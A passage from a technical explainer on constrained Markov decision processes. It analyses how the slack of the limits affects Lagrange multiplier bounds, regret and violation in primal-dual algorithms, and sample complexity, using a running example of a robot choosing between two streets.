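Later algorithms use the same ceiling with small variations. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies a single constraint in a changing environment. When every episode's problem has slack of at least ρ, the optimal multiplier in each episode lies between 0 and H/ρ. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) allows many constraints and clips each multiplier separately at 2/(ρ(1−γ)). Here 1/(1−γ) replaces H because the agent runs indefinitely and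 discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step.

The bound applies to the sum of the multipliers. Clipping each one separately is therefore too loose when many people have limits, since m multipliers can add up to m times the ceiling. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024), which learns from a fixed data set and scales total reward to lie between 0 and 1, instead caps the sum at 1 + 1/ρ. The number of samples in its guarantee is then proportional to 1/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) also caps the sum at one more than the bound. The extra 1 ensures that the penalty for breaking a limit is strictly larger than any reward gained by breaking it.

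All these ceilings require a value for ρ. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out that their algorithm in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* needs only a lower bound on the margin of a known safe policy. Underestimating the slack gives a ceiling that is valid but higher than necessary.

### A bound for each person

The derivation passed through a more informative inequality before it replaced every margin by the smallest one:

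Σ_i λ*_i s_i ≤ r·q* − r·q̄.

Each term on the left is one person's multiplier times that person's own margin. If q̄ is a permitted policy, no term is negative, so each λ*_i is at most the reward gap divided by s_i. A person's multiplier therefore can't be large if some permitted policy leaves that person a wide margin while giving up little reward.

For example, the robot that starts with p = 0.42 under limits of 0.6 leaves margins of 0.18 beside A and 0.02 beside B, and its reward gap is 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18. The standard bound divides this by the smaller margin and allows the multipliers to add up to 9. If the designer also replaces the reward gap by H, the bound rises to 50. The finer inequality is

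0.18 λ_A + 0.02 λ_B ≤ 0.18,

which shows that λ_A is at most 1, its true value. The bound on λ_B is still 9, because this policy leaves the person beside B so little room. A coin-tossing robot gives a different inequality, 0.1 λ_A + 0.1 λ_B ≤ 0.1, so the two multipliers together are at most 1.

The derivation does not require q̄ to be safe. For a robot that always takes route A, the margins are −0.4 and 0.6 and the reward gap is −0.4, so

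−0.4 λ_A + 0.6 λ_B ≤ −0.4.

This means that λ_A is at least 1 + 1.5 λ_B. The only pair (λ_A, λ_B) that also satisfies the coin-toss inequality is (1, 0). Safe policies therefore give upper bounds on the multipliers, and unsafe policies with high reward give lower bounds.

### The price can stay at 1

Suppose both limits in the two-route problem are 0.5 + ρ, where ρ is the slack. The best permitted policy then takes route A with probability 0.5 + ρ. The multipliers are 1 and 0 for every positive ρ below 0.5, for the same reason as with limits of 0.6. But the loosened bound H/ρ grows as the slack shrinks, from 10 at ρ = 0.1 to 1,000 at ρ = 0.001 and a million at ρ = 0.000001.

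The discrepancy comes entirely from replacing the reward gap with H. A robot that tosses a fair coin has a margin of ρ on both sides and earns 0.5, which is ρ less than the best permitted reward. The reward gap divided by the slack is therefore ρ/ρ = 1, which equals the sum of the multipliers. As the limits tighten, the best permitted policy and the policy that attains the slack converge, and the reward gap shrinks as fast as the slack.

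In any CMDP with positive slack, a good choice of q̄ makes the bound exact before it is loosened. One such choice is the best policy when every limit is tightened by a small amount s. The best reward is piecewise linear in s, so for small enough s, the reward gap divided by s equals the largest possible sum of optimal multipliers. However, finding this policy requires much of the knowledge a learner lacks at the start. The learner does know H, which is one reason H/ρ is so common.

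### At zero slack the set of correct prices is unbounded

With limits of 0.5 and 0.5, which leave the robot only p = 0.5, the Lagrangian is

p + λ_A(0.5 − p) + λ_B(p − 0.5).

If λ_A exceeds λ_B by exactly 1, the terms in p cancel and every policy has the value 0.5, which is also the best permitted reward. Any other difference gives some policy a value above 0.5. The optimal multipliers are therefore (1 + t, t) for every t ≥ 0, including (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1,001, 1,000). A switch from route B to route A adds 1 to the reward, adds a penalty of 1 + t and removes a penalty of t. The t terms cancel, so only the difference between the multipliers affects the robot, however large they are.

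The set of optimal multipliers is unbounded in every feasible CMDP with zero slack. By the formula for ρ in terms of weights, there are non-negative weights w that sum to 1 for which no policy brings the weighted harm below the weighted limit. For any t > 0, adding t times these weights to optimal multipliers changes the Lagrangian of each policy q by t(w·b − Σ_i w_i c_i·q). This change is never positive, so g does not rise and the new multipliers are also optimal. In the two-route problem the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so both multipliers rise by equal amounts. When ρ is positive, the sum of the optimal multipliers is at most H/ρ. The set of optimal multipliers of a feasible CMDP is thus bounded exactly when the slack is positive.

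This is a special case of a classical equivalence that goes back to Gauvin's *A necessary and sufficient regularity condition to have bounded multipliers* (1977). *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) states that the set of multipliers is non-empty and bounded if and only if the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition holds. For inequality constraints, this condition requires a direction in which every constraint at its limit starts to loosen. A summary of convex optimisation theory on MIT OpenCourseWare gives one implication for linear constraints, that optimal multipliers exist if the problem is feasible and form a bounded set if it is strictly feasible.

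Gauvin's theorem also covers non-convex problems. In a convex problem with smooth inequality constraints, the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition is equivalent to Slater's, because moving towards a strictly feasible point loosens every constraint that is at its limit, and a short enough step in a direction that loosens them all reaches a strictly feasible point. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* also identifies the directions in which the set of multipliers is unbounded as the "singular" multipliers, which satisfy the optimality conditions with the objective left out. In a CMDP with zero slack, the minimising weights w are singular multipliers.

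Some people's multipliers stay bounded even at zero slack. If any permitted policy leaves person i a positive margin s_i, the inequality for individual multipliers gives λ_i ≤ H/s_i, even if that policy leaves other people no margin. A person's multiplier can be arbitrarily large only if every permitted policy holds that person exactly at their limit.

### Nearly correct prices

A learner with noisy estimates cannot locate the minimum of g exactly, so it matters how quickly g rises away from the minimum. When ρ is positive, adding t times the minimising weights to λ* raises g by at most tρ, so g is almost flat in that direction if the slack is tiny.

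With limits of 0.501, g has its minimum of 0.501 at the optimal multipliers (1, 0). At (6, 5), the multipliers add up to 11 instead of 1, yet g is 0.511, only 0.01 above its minimum. Efroni and colleagues' theorem says that if g(λ) is within η of the minimum, the multipliers add up to at most (reward gap + η)/ρ. Here the coin-tossing policy gives (0.001 + 0.01)/0.001 = 11, so the bound is again exact. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) includes a similar result and attributes it to Nedić and Ozdaglar. When the slack is small, a learner's multipliers can therefore be far from the optimal ones, even if the optimal ones are small.

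### When a price really is high

Suppose that only one person has a limit and the agent chooses between two actions. One earns 1 and exceeds the limit by κ, while the other earns nothing and stays below the limit by ρ, which is then the slack. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the expected cost exceeds the limit by pκ − (1 − p)ρ. The largest permitted p is therefore ρ/(ρ + κ), which is also the best reward. Loosening the limit by a small δ raises p by δ/(ρ + κ), so the multiplier is

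λ = 1/(ρ + κ).

If ρ and κ are both 0.001, the multiplier is 500, half of the loosened bound of 1,000. If κ rises to 0.5 while ρ stays at 0.001, the multiplier falls to about 2, although the slack and the loosened bound don't change.

The sum ρ + κ is the difference in harm between the two actions, and it doesn't depend on where the limit lies. For example, if one action causes 0.302 units of expected harm and the other 0.300, the multiplier is 500 for any limit strictly between these values. Moving the limit from 0.301 towards 0.300 drives the slack to zero but leaves the multiplier at 500. The multiplier is large because the agent gains one unit of reward for an extra 0.002 units of harm. The penalty for that extra harm is 500 × 0.002 = 1, which equals the reward gained.

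A similar argument works for any number of people, provided that the transitions, rewards and costs stay fixed and only the limits change. Finding the optimal multipliers is itself a linear programme, and the limits appear only in its objective, so changing them does not change the set of allowed multipliers. This set has finitely many corners, and at least one of them is optimal whenever the original problem is feasible. There are therefore always optimal multipliers no larger than the largest multiplier at any corner, however small the slack. In the two-route problem, the only corners are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Vanishing slack removes the guarantee that all optimal multipliers are bounded, but it does not by itself make the smallest optimal multipliers large.

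In a CMDP, the best reward can't become infinitely steep because it is piecewise linear in the limits. Without this linearity, the multiplier could grow without bound. For example, the summary on MIT OpenCourseWare includes the function −√x for x between 0 and 1, whose slope is −1/(2√x). If √x were the best reward under a limit of x, the multiplier would be 1/(2√x), which goes to infinity as x approaches zero, and no multiplier would exist at zero.

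### Prices in a growing town

Adding a person changes the list of costs, which can add corners with larger multipliers. If the new people have the same costs as existing residents, the largest multiplier does not increase. With a million people on the two streets and every limit at 0.6, the people beside A have multipliers that sum to 1 and can be divided among them in any proportion, and everyone beside B has a multiplier of zero. In general, some optimal set of multipliers has at most D non-zero entries, where D is the dimension of the set of occupancy measures. A new person whose harm hardly depends on what the agent does can have a very large multiplier, as in the example with 0.300 and 0.302, but only if the limit falls within the narrow range of harm that the agent's choices can produce.

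When a town splits a fixed budget among more and more streets, the sum of the multipliers can grow even though no individual multiplier does. In the town with 1,000 streets, each resident has a limit of 0.0012, the slack is 0.0002 and H/ρ is 5,000. If only one street earns a reward, of 1, the multiplier for its resident is 1 and the others are zero. If instead 833 streets earn 1 each and the other 167 earn nothing, the robot uses all 833 up to their limits, for a total of 0.9996 trips a day, and has to make the remaining 0.0004 on streets that earn nothing. Loosening the limit on any of the 833 lets the robot move part of that remainder to a street that earns 1. The multiplier for each of these residents is therefore 1, and the sum is 833.

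The standard bound gives the right total for the multipliers here if the designer keeps the reward gap in the numerator. Choosing a street uniformly at random earns 0.833, so the reward gap is 0.1666, and dividing it by the slack of 0.0002 gives 833. The same policy gives a poor bound on each individual multiplier, which is also 833. Avoiding one rewarded street and making those trips on unrewarded streets gives a better bound for that street's resident. This policy leaves the resident a margin of 0.0012, lowers the reward by 0.0012 and keeps everyone else within their limits, so the resident's multiplier is at most 0.0012/0.0012 = 1. An algorithm that clips each of the 1,000 multipliers at H/ρ would let them add up to five million.

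## What happens to regret and violation in primal-dual learning?

An unnecessarily high price ceiling weakens a learning algorithm's guarantees, even if the correct prices are low. In a primal-dual algorithm, the policy learner's loss is the sum of everyone's costs, each multiplied by that person's current price, minus the reward. If the prices add up to Λ, this loss can vary over a range of about H(1 + Λ) per episode. Standard learners have regret proportional to the range of their losses times √T, so a price ceiling of H/ρ puts a factor of 1/ρ into the bounds on regret or violation.

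### One inequality for both measures

The analysis treats the policy and the prices as two separate learners. The policy learner's own regret is the priced reward it loses relative to q*, at the prices charged in each episode. The price learner's own regret compares the prices it charged with fixed prices λ. Let R be a bound on the sum of the two. Since q* breaks no limit, penalties never push its priced reward below r·q*. Adding the two regrets therefore gives, for every list of prices λ in the allowed range,

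Σ_t (r·q* − r·q_t) + Σ_i λ_i Σ_t (c_i·q_t − b_i) ≤ R.

Setting every λ_i to zero shows that the regret is at most R. To bound the violation, set λ_i to the ceiling M for the person with the largest total and to zero for everyone else. The regret plus M times the signed violation is then at most R. If M is at least twice the sum of the optimal multipliers, the signed violation is at most 2R/M, by the same argument as in the previous section.

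R grows roughly in proportion to M. A small slack requires a large M, which raises the regret bound. In the violation bound, the increases in R and M largely cancel.

The last step works only if the reward stays the same from one episode to the next. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains that when rewards change, the duality argument needs a different comparison policy in every episode, but the policy learner's guarantee is relative to one fixed policy.

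### OptPrimalDual-CMDP

Efroni and colleagues did this analysis in 2020 for their algorithm OptPrimalDual-CMDP. The algorithm estimates transitions and costs from past episodes, and lowers its cost estimates for rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. After each episode, it slightly adjusts the policy and the Lagrange multipliers. Each multiplier has the ceiling B from the previous section, which the designer has to supply in advance.

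Up to logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with T, their bounds are

- regret ≤ H²√T · (√(SN) + 1 + mB);
- signed violation ≤ H²√T · ((1 + 1/B)√(mSN) + m).

Here S is the number of states and N is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to. With B = H/ρ, the regret bound contains mH/ρ, but the violation bound has no such term. The violation bound has a factor of 1 + 1/B, which falls towards 1 as the slack shrinks. The paper writes this factor as 1 + 1/ρ because it uses ρ for B.

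The product mB comes from clipping each dual variable separately. The same paper includes a slower algorithm, OptDual-CMDP, which finds the best policy for the current dual variables in every episode instead of adjusting the previous policy. This removes the regret from gradual adjustment, and the term in the regret bound that depends on the dual variables drops from H²(1 + mB)√T to HB√(mT). With 1,000 people, H = 10 and B = 10, the term falls from about 1,000,000√T to about 3,200√T.

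Buckley and colleagues find the same product, mU, when the learner has a simulator. Their bound on the reward shortfall includes the term mU/((1−γ)√T), where m is the number of people, U is the ceiling on each Lagrange multiplier, and T counts updates instead of episodes. If either m or U doubles, keeping this term constant takes four times as many updates.

### PDB-PS: learning without knowing the slack

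The algorithm that Stradi and colleagues proposed in their best-of-both-worlds paper, PDB-PS (primal-dual bandit policy search), does not need ρ as an input. After each episode it observes only the rewards and costs along the path the agent took. It starts with all prices at zero and a policy that picks every action with equal probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Play the current policy for one episode.
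2. Compute the priced loss of each state and action on the path, and add one plus the sum of the prices so that no loss is negative.
3. Update the policy, with a step size that shrinks if the losses have had a wide range so far.
4. Move each person's price by η times the amount by which their observed cost exceeded the limit, or fell short of it, and clip the price to the range from 0 to T^(1/4).

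If the slack is large enough, the clipping never takes effect. The condition is

ρ ≥ T^(−1/8) · H · √(112m),

and when it holds, the sum of the prices stays below Λ = 112mH²/ρ² in every episode, with high probability. Regret and signed violation are then both of order Λ√T. With ρ known, the designer could simply cap the sum of the prices at a level of order H/ρ. Not knowing it raises the bound on the prices by a factor of roughly 112mH/ρ.

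The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the total price rose above Λ for the first time after some episode. One episode can raise the total by at most mHη, so the climb from about 2H/ρ to Λ must have taken many episodes, and the total was at least 2H/ρ throughout. A policy that attains the slack leaves everyone a margin of at least ρ, so at those prices its margins are worth at least ρ · 2H/ρ = 2H per episode. The policy learner has little regret relative to this policy, so the learner's priced reward must have averaged nearly 2H during the climb.

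The ordinary reward is at most H per episode, so for the priced reward to average nearly 2H, the rest would have to come from credits for staying below the limits. Setting every price to zero would have removed those credits, and the price learner's regret relative to that choice is also small. The credits therefore averaged at most slightly more than zero, and the priced reward averaged at most slightly more than H. A total price above Λ would have required an average of nearly 2H, so the total price never rose above Λ.

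This argument needs both learners to do well during the climb, whenever it happens. An ordinary regret guarantee covers only the whole run, so good episodes elsewhere could offset a bad stretch. Stradi and colleagues therefore bound the regret over every interval of consecutive episodes. They do this by mixing a small amount of uniform choice into each policy update, so that no action's probability falls below 1/(TA), where A is the number of actions. The policy can then return quickly to an action it had almost abandoned if that action becomes the best one.

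The price bound also limits the violation directly. Each price starts at zero, rises by η for every unit of violation, and falls by η for every unit of margin, but never below zero. As long as the upper clipping never takes effect, person i's final price is at least η times that person's total observed violation, so the violation is at most Λ/η plus a small sampling error. This argument does not use the separation step that fails when rewards change, so the bounds also hold for arbitrary rewards, provided that costs still follow a fixed distribution. However, 1/η is proportional to m√T, so the full violation bound grows as m²/ρ², while the regret bound grows as m/ρ².

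### The T^(3/4) fallback

If the slack is too small for the condition, each multiplier is limited only by its cap of T^(1/4). The multipliers then add up to at most mT^(1/4), and regret and violation are both of order T^(3/4). This result holds even with zero slack, as long as some policy meets all the limits.

The exponent 1/4 balances regret against violation. With a ceiling of T^a, the policy learner's regret is of order T^a · √T. A lower ceiling reduces this regret but permits more violation. Over the whole run, the agent can gain at most HT in reward by breaking limits, and at a penalty of T^a per unit of violation, this gain can offset violations of about HT/T^a. The regret exponent, a + 1/2, equals the violation exponent, 1 − a, at a = 1/4.

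After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, ignoring constants. Both still tend to zero when divided by the number of episodes.

### How many episodes the condition requires

The condition on ρ is equivalent to Λ ≤ T^(1/4), which means that the bound on the total price is no higher than the ceiling on a single price. Taking fourth powers gives

T ≥ (112m)⁴ · (H/ρ)⁸.

| Problem | m | ρ/H | Price bound Λ | Episodes required |
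|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, largest possible slack | 1 | 1 | 112 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Two routes, limits of 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 22,400 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| A thousand people, moderate slack | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| A thousand streets sharing 1.2 units of harm | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 6.1 × 10⁴⁹ |

A robot that makes 1,000 trips a day would take about 430 years to reach the first figure. So for any realistic run with many people, the T^(3/4) guarantee is the one that applies to PDB-PS.

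If ρ falls as 1/m, as it does when a town splits a fixed budget, Λ grows as m³. The regret bound then grows as m³ and the full violation bound as m⁴. For OptPrimalDual-CMDP with B = H/ρ, the regret bound grows as m² and the violation bound as m.

These upper bounds do not predict performance. In the two-route problem the correct prices add up to 1, and the proof gives no reason to expect PDB-PS's prices to get anywhere near 22,400. The constants are also too large for the bound to be informative in practice. With the step size from the proof, the robot would need more than 10²⁴ trips before the violation bound fell below 0.4 per trip, and it cannot exceed a limit of 0.6 by more than that anyway. Failing the condition means only that this proof does not apply.

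The one direct effect of small slack on the multipliers is that they come down slowly when they are too high. Under the weights w that determine the slack, the weighted average of people's margins is at most ρ for every policy, so one episode lowers the weighted average of their multipliers by at most ηρ in expectation, unless the ceiling cuts a multiplier. With a step size of 0.01, an excess of 1 in this average takes at least 1,000 episodes to disappear if the slack is 0.1, and at least 100,000 if it is 0.001. In the two-route problem, an equal excess in both multipliers does not change which route the robot prefers, but it makes the losses the robot learns from larger and noisier.

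### When costs can change arbitrarily

So far, each person's costs have come from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial setting, they can change arbitrarily between episodes, for example because residents' routines change or somebody manipulates the measurements. Regret then compares the learner with the best single policy that satisfies every limit on average over the run. As Stradi and colleagues recount, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than T in this setting.

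PDB-PS still keeps the signed violation of order Λ√T, again if ρ satisfies the condition. For the reward, it guarantees only a fraction

ρ/(ρ + H)

of what the comparison policy earns, minus lower-order terms. With H = 10 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.1%. Even with the largest possible slack, ρ = H, it is only half.

The fraction comes from mixing two policies. The comparison policy q* satisfies the limits on average, but in a single episode it could exceed one by as much as H. The policy that attains the slack stays at least ρ below every limit in every episode. A mixture that gives q* a weight of ρ/(ρ + H) and the cautious policy the remaining H/(ρ + H) has an excess of at most

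(ρ · H − H · ρ)/(ρ + H) = 0,

so it is safe in every episode. The learner does nearly as well as this mixture, which earns at least its share of q*'s reward.

That calculation counts the cautious policy's reward as zero. Suppose the costs and rewards in the two-route problem happen to stay the same, with limits of 0.6. The guaranteed reward is then 1/11 of the best permitted reward of 0.6, or about 0.055. But the cautious policy is the coin toss, which earns 0.5, and including its share brings the mixture's reward to about 0.51. The small fraction is therefore most worrying when the cautious policy earns almost nothing, as with a robot that has to stay in its depot.

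The slack in this setting has to hold in every episode, so each episode in effect adds m more limits, and ρ can only stay the same or fall as the run gets longer.

The fraction disappears if regret is measured against a less demanding benchmark, the best policy that satisfies everyone's limit in every episode. Both regret and violation are then again of order Λ√T, or T^(3/4) when the condition fails. This benchmark is arguably more suitable for per-person limits, since the other one includes policies that harm a resident badly on some days and make up for it on others.

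### Harm that later safety cancels

All the violation bounds above are for signed violation, which lets safe episodes offset harmful ones. Primal-dual methods tend to alternate between safe and harmful episodes. Suppose the limits are 0.6 and the robot always takes the better route under the current multipliers. While the multiplier for the person beside A is below 1, the robot takes A, and each trip raises that multiplier by 0.4η. Once the multiplier is above 1, the robot takes B, and each trip lowers it by 0.6η. The multiplier hovers around 1, and the robot takes A on about 60% of trips.

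The policy is almost perfect by the signed measures, with an average reward of 0.6, the best that the limits permit, and a signed violation close to zero. Yet every trip along A exceeds that resident's limit by 0.4, which adds up to a positive violation of about 240 per 1,000 trips. With limits of 0.5 + ρ, the positive violation is 0.25 − ρ² per trip, so ample slack, which improves the other guarantees, hardly reduces the violation from this oscillation.

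*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes the signed measure as the standard one for budgets and long-run averages. That suits a harm such as total noise exposure, where a quiet week can offset a loud one, but it does not suit injuries. It can also fail someone who lives beside A only during a bad stretch, because the next tenant gets the good stretch that offsets it.

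The same problem affects the policy the town keeps after training. The usual guarantee is for a mixture, which means picking one of the past policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the limits then hold only on average over the draw, and that any single policy may violate them significantly. In the example, a town that drew one policy and kept it would have a 60% chance of sending the robot past the same house on every future trip. Drawing again before each trip would avoid this, but the town would have to store every policy.

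Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weaker guarantee comes from the method itself and not just their proof. Simulations by Müller and colleagues support this. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions, five steps and one limit, in which reward and safety conflicted, because otherwise the limit would have been easy to satisfy. The original primal-dual algorithm kept violating the limit throughout the simulations. A larger learning rate made its oscillations faster but no smaller. It still did better than Müller and colleagues' own algorithm on the signed measures.

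### What bounds on positive violation assume

Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective and shrinking every Lagrange multiplier slightly at each update. Their algorithm was the first efficient primal-dual method with a bound on positive violation that grows more slowly than T; an earlier primal-dual method needed exponential running time. The bound is of order T^0.93 for both positive violation and a version of regret that counts only the episodes in which the reward falls short.

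The paper describes its algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but the settings in its theorem depend on the slack. The theorem assumes a policy with a positive margin Ξ, caps each price at (H/Ξ) · T^(1/14) and makes the step size proportional to Ξ. The constants in the bound also grow polynomially in 1/Ξ. The cap is higher than usual because, with several limits, the bound on each person's violation includes the term H²/Ξ divided by the cap.

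The exponent 0.93 is 13/14 rounded, so the bound on average violation per episode falls only as T^(−1/14). Halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm did better than the theory suggests, with settings chosen by experiment.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) later reduced the exponent from 0.93 to 0.5 for both regret and violation, using another primal-dual method. To bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and of every limit, Lu and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations, compared with 1/ε^10 for Müller and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 evaluations instead of ten billion. The comparison is only approximate because Lu and colleagues study discounted problems without a fixed episode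 length. A good final policy also does not undo harm done during training.

A bound of V on total positive violation also means that any one person's limit can be exceeded by ε or more in at most V/ε episodes. Müller and colleagues add that a learner can be strictly safe in most episodes if it tightens every limit by an amount of order T^(−1/28) at their rate. But this lowers the slack ρ by the same amount, so the adjustment has to be smaller than ρ. Ignoring constants, a slack of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁸ episodes.

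## What does small slack cost when no violation is allowed?

A learner estimates people's costs from finite data, so a policy that appears to just meet a limit may slightly exceed it. When no violation is allowed, the learner usually tightens every limit by an allowance Δ that covers the estimation error, then looks for the best policy under the tightened limits. This rules out some rewarding policies, and the loss of reward can be large when the slack is small.

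### The reward cost of tightening

In the earlier problem with one limit and two actions, suppose that the first action earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.001, while the second earns nothing and stays 0.001 below it. The agent can take the first action half the time, for a reward of 0.5. If the learner tightens the limit by 0.0005, the agent can take the first action only a quarter of the time, and the best reward falls to 0.25. This loss of 0.25 equals the Lagrange multiplier times the tightening, 500 × 0.0005. If the learner tightens the limit by 0.001, the agent can take only the second action. With any more tightening, no policy meets the limit.

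A mixture of two policies gives a general bound on the loss. Let the agent follow a policy that attains the slack with probability Δ/ρ, and the best permitted policy otherwise. The best permitted policy breaks no limit and the other keeps everyone at least ρ below theirs, so under the mixture everyone's expected cost is at least Δ below the limit. The mixture gives up at most a fraction Δ/ρ of the difference in reward between the two policies, so tightening costs at most

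ΔH/ρ.

Liu and colleagues use the same bound for the reward lost per episode. The bound does not grow with the number of people, because the policy that attains the slack keeps every person's cost below its limit by at least that amount.

To lose no more than ε, the learner can therefore set Δ to ερ/H. The error of an average of n observations shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it to Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, or H²/(ε²ρ²). Because the tolerance ε and the slack ρ are multiplied in the denominator, the number of observations becomes very large when both are small.

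Some problems with small slack are less demanding. In the two-route problem with limits of 0.5 + ρ, tightening both limits by Δ lowers the best reward by exactly Δ, as long as Δ is at most ρ. The learner then needs an error below both ε and ρ, but not below their product. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the required error is 0.001 instead of 0.0001, which takes about a million observations instead of a hundred million.

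### Returning a policy that breaks no limit

In 2022, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* gave the first matching upper and lower bounds for strict feasibility, for a learner with a simulator and one limit. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transitions, tightens the limit by an amount proportional to ε(1−γ)ρ, and solves the estimated problem with a primal-dual method. It needs ρ as an input, but an estimate within a factor of two is enough.

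Later work extended the result to other settings. The table gives the bounds for S states and A actions, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Samples or episodes that suffice | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | the same |
| Long-run average reward, with a simulator | SA·W/(ε²ρ²) | the same, with a restriction |
| Linear, discounted, with a simulator | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ρ²) | d²/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) |
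| Episodes of length H, no simulator | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | the same |

The second row comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025). Here W is a bound on how long any policy takes to settle into the states it keeps revisiting, plus a bound on how much the starting state can change total reward or cost. The upper bound needs an extra condition on the variance of these totals. The lower bound with the full W applies only to algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. In the proof, the empirical limit is at most 6ερ/128 tighter than one that the best policy is sure to meet, and the multiplier is at most 3/ρ, so tightening lowers the reward by at most their product, about 0.14ε.

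*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2026) proves the bounds in the third row, which apply to problems described linearly by d features. These bounds don't depend on the number of states, but they still contain the factor 1/(ε²ρ²). The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

The fourth row gives Liu and colleagues' result for a learner that must gather data by running episodes. Their algorithm tightens the limit by ερ/(2H). The lower bound from the simulator setting also applies here, because a simulator can generate whole episodes. If an online learner needed less data than the bound, running it on simulated episodes would contradict the bound.

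Strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ρ)² compared with allowing violations of up to ε. When the slack ρ is a tenth of the episode length H, the factor is 100. In the town with 1,000 streets, where H is 1 and ρ is 0.0002, it is 25 million.

All of these results concern the returned policy, and the policies that the online learner runs while learning may break the limit. The returned policy is also usually a mixture, which has the drawback already described for primal-dual learning. In the average-reward setting, Wei and colleagues have the agent draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever, so even a strictly feasible returned policy can send the robot past the same house on every trip.

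### A hard instance

A small example shows why no algorithm can avoid the 1/(ε²ρ²) factor. One action has reward 0 and a cost ρ below the limit. The other has reward 1 and a cost either exactly at the limit or 2ερ above it, and the learner does not know which.

If the rewarding action's cost is exactly at the limit, the best reward is 1, and a policy within ε of it must take that action with probability at least 1 − ε. If the action's cost is 2ερ above the limit, a safe policy can take it with probability at most 1/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.1, these bounds are 0.9 and about 0.833, so no policy is acceptable in both cases and the learner has to tell them apart. With ρ = 0.001, the two possible costs differ by only 0.0002. If individual observations are as noisy as a coin toss, telling the costs apart takes on the order of 1/0.0002², or 25 million, observations.

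*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* places a question of this kind inside a larger problem. Fixed paths lead from the starting state to many separate states, where each action keeps the agent in place with some probability and otherwise moves it on. The construction uses one reference problem and SA variants, each of which slightly changes the probability of staying for one action in one state. A learner that works on all of them must detect the change wherever it is, which accounts for the factor SA. Wei and colleagues use a similar design. In their reference problem, a safe and near-optimal policy must spend more than two-thirds of its time on a baseline action, and in each variant it must spend less than two-thirds.

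### Does the cost grow with the number of people?

Buckley and colleagues give an upper bound of m³/ρ² for strict feasibility. They also list a bound proportional to m/ρ² for an algorithm that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, but that bound grows faster with the horizon. If ρ falls as 1/m, the first bound grows as m⁵ and the second as m³, so a tenfold increase in population raises them by factors of 100,000 and 1,000.

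None of the lower bounds above contains m, so they do not show that such growth is necessary. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the problem may require less than m³. They trace the extra m² to a step in the proof that covers every combination of multipliers the algorithm might use. If each multiplier can take k values, there are k^m combinations. The logarithm of k^m is proportional to m, and a later step squares that logarithm.

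If the costs are known and only the transitions are not, a cruder method avoids the growth with m. The learner samples every state and action until its estimated transition probabilities are accurate enough to predict any cost between 0 and 1 under any policy. That accuracy is enough for any number of people. The learner then tightens every limit by the remaining error and solves the linear programme. By the mixing argument, the loss is at most of order ΔH/ρ. The method needs a number of samples proportional to S²A/(ε²ρ²), times a power of H. The extra factor of S comes from predicting costs for every policy at once. If the learner also has to estimate the costs, and each sample reveals everyone's cost, the number of samples grows only logarithmically with m.

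The remaining source of growth is the slack itself. Putting ρ = 1/m into the one-person lower bound gives m², but this applies to the hardest problem with that slack, and a particular town may be easier. Suppose the town with 1,000 streets wants to check a policy that chooses a street uniformly at random, so that each resident is harmed on one trip in a thousand. Measuring that frequency to within a tenth of the slack, or Δ = 0.00002, takes about 0.001/0.00002² = 2.5 million trips, while the general formula 1/Δ² would give 2.5 billion. Fewer trips are enough because harm to each resident is rare, so its measured frequency varies little from sample to sample. As a result, the number of trips grows in proportion to the number of streets instead of its square. Finding the best policy is harder than checking one, but the rarity of harm can reduce the number of trips there too.

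### Limits that must hold in every episode

A stricter requirement is that every policy the learner runs, including the first, keeps everyone's expected cost within the limit. At the start, the learner has no data, so any choice might break a limit. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can meet this requirement and still have regret that grows more slowly than T. Stradi and colleagues therefore give the learner a strictly safe policy and its costs. They argue that real applications often have such a policy, such as doing nothing.

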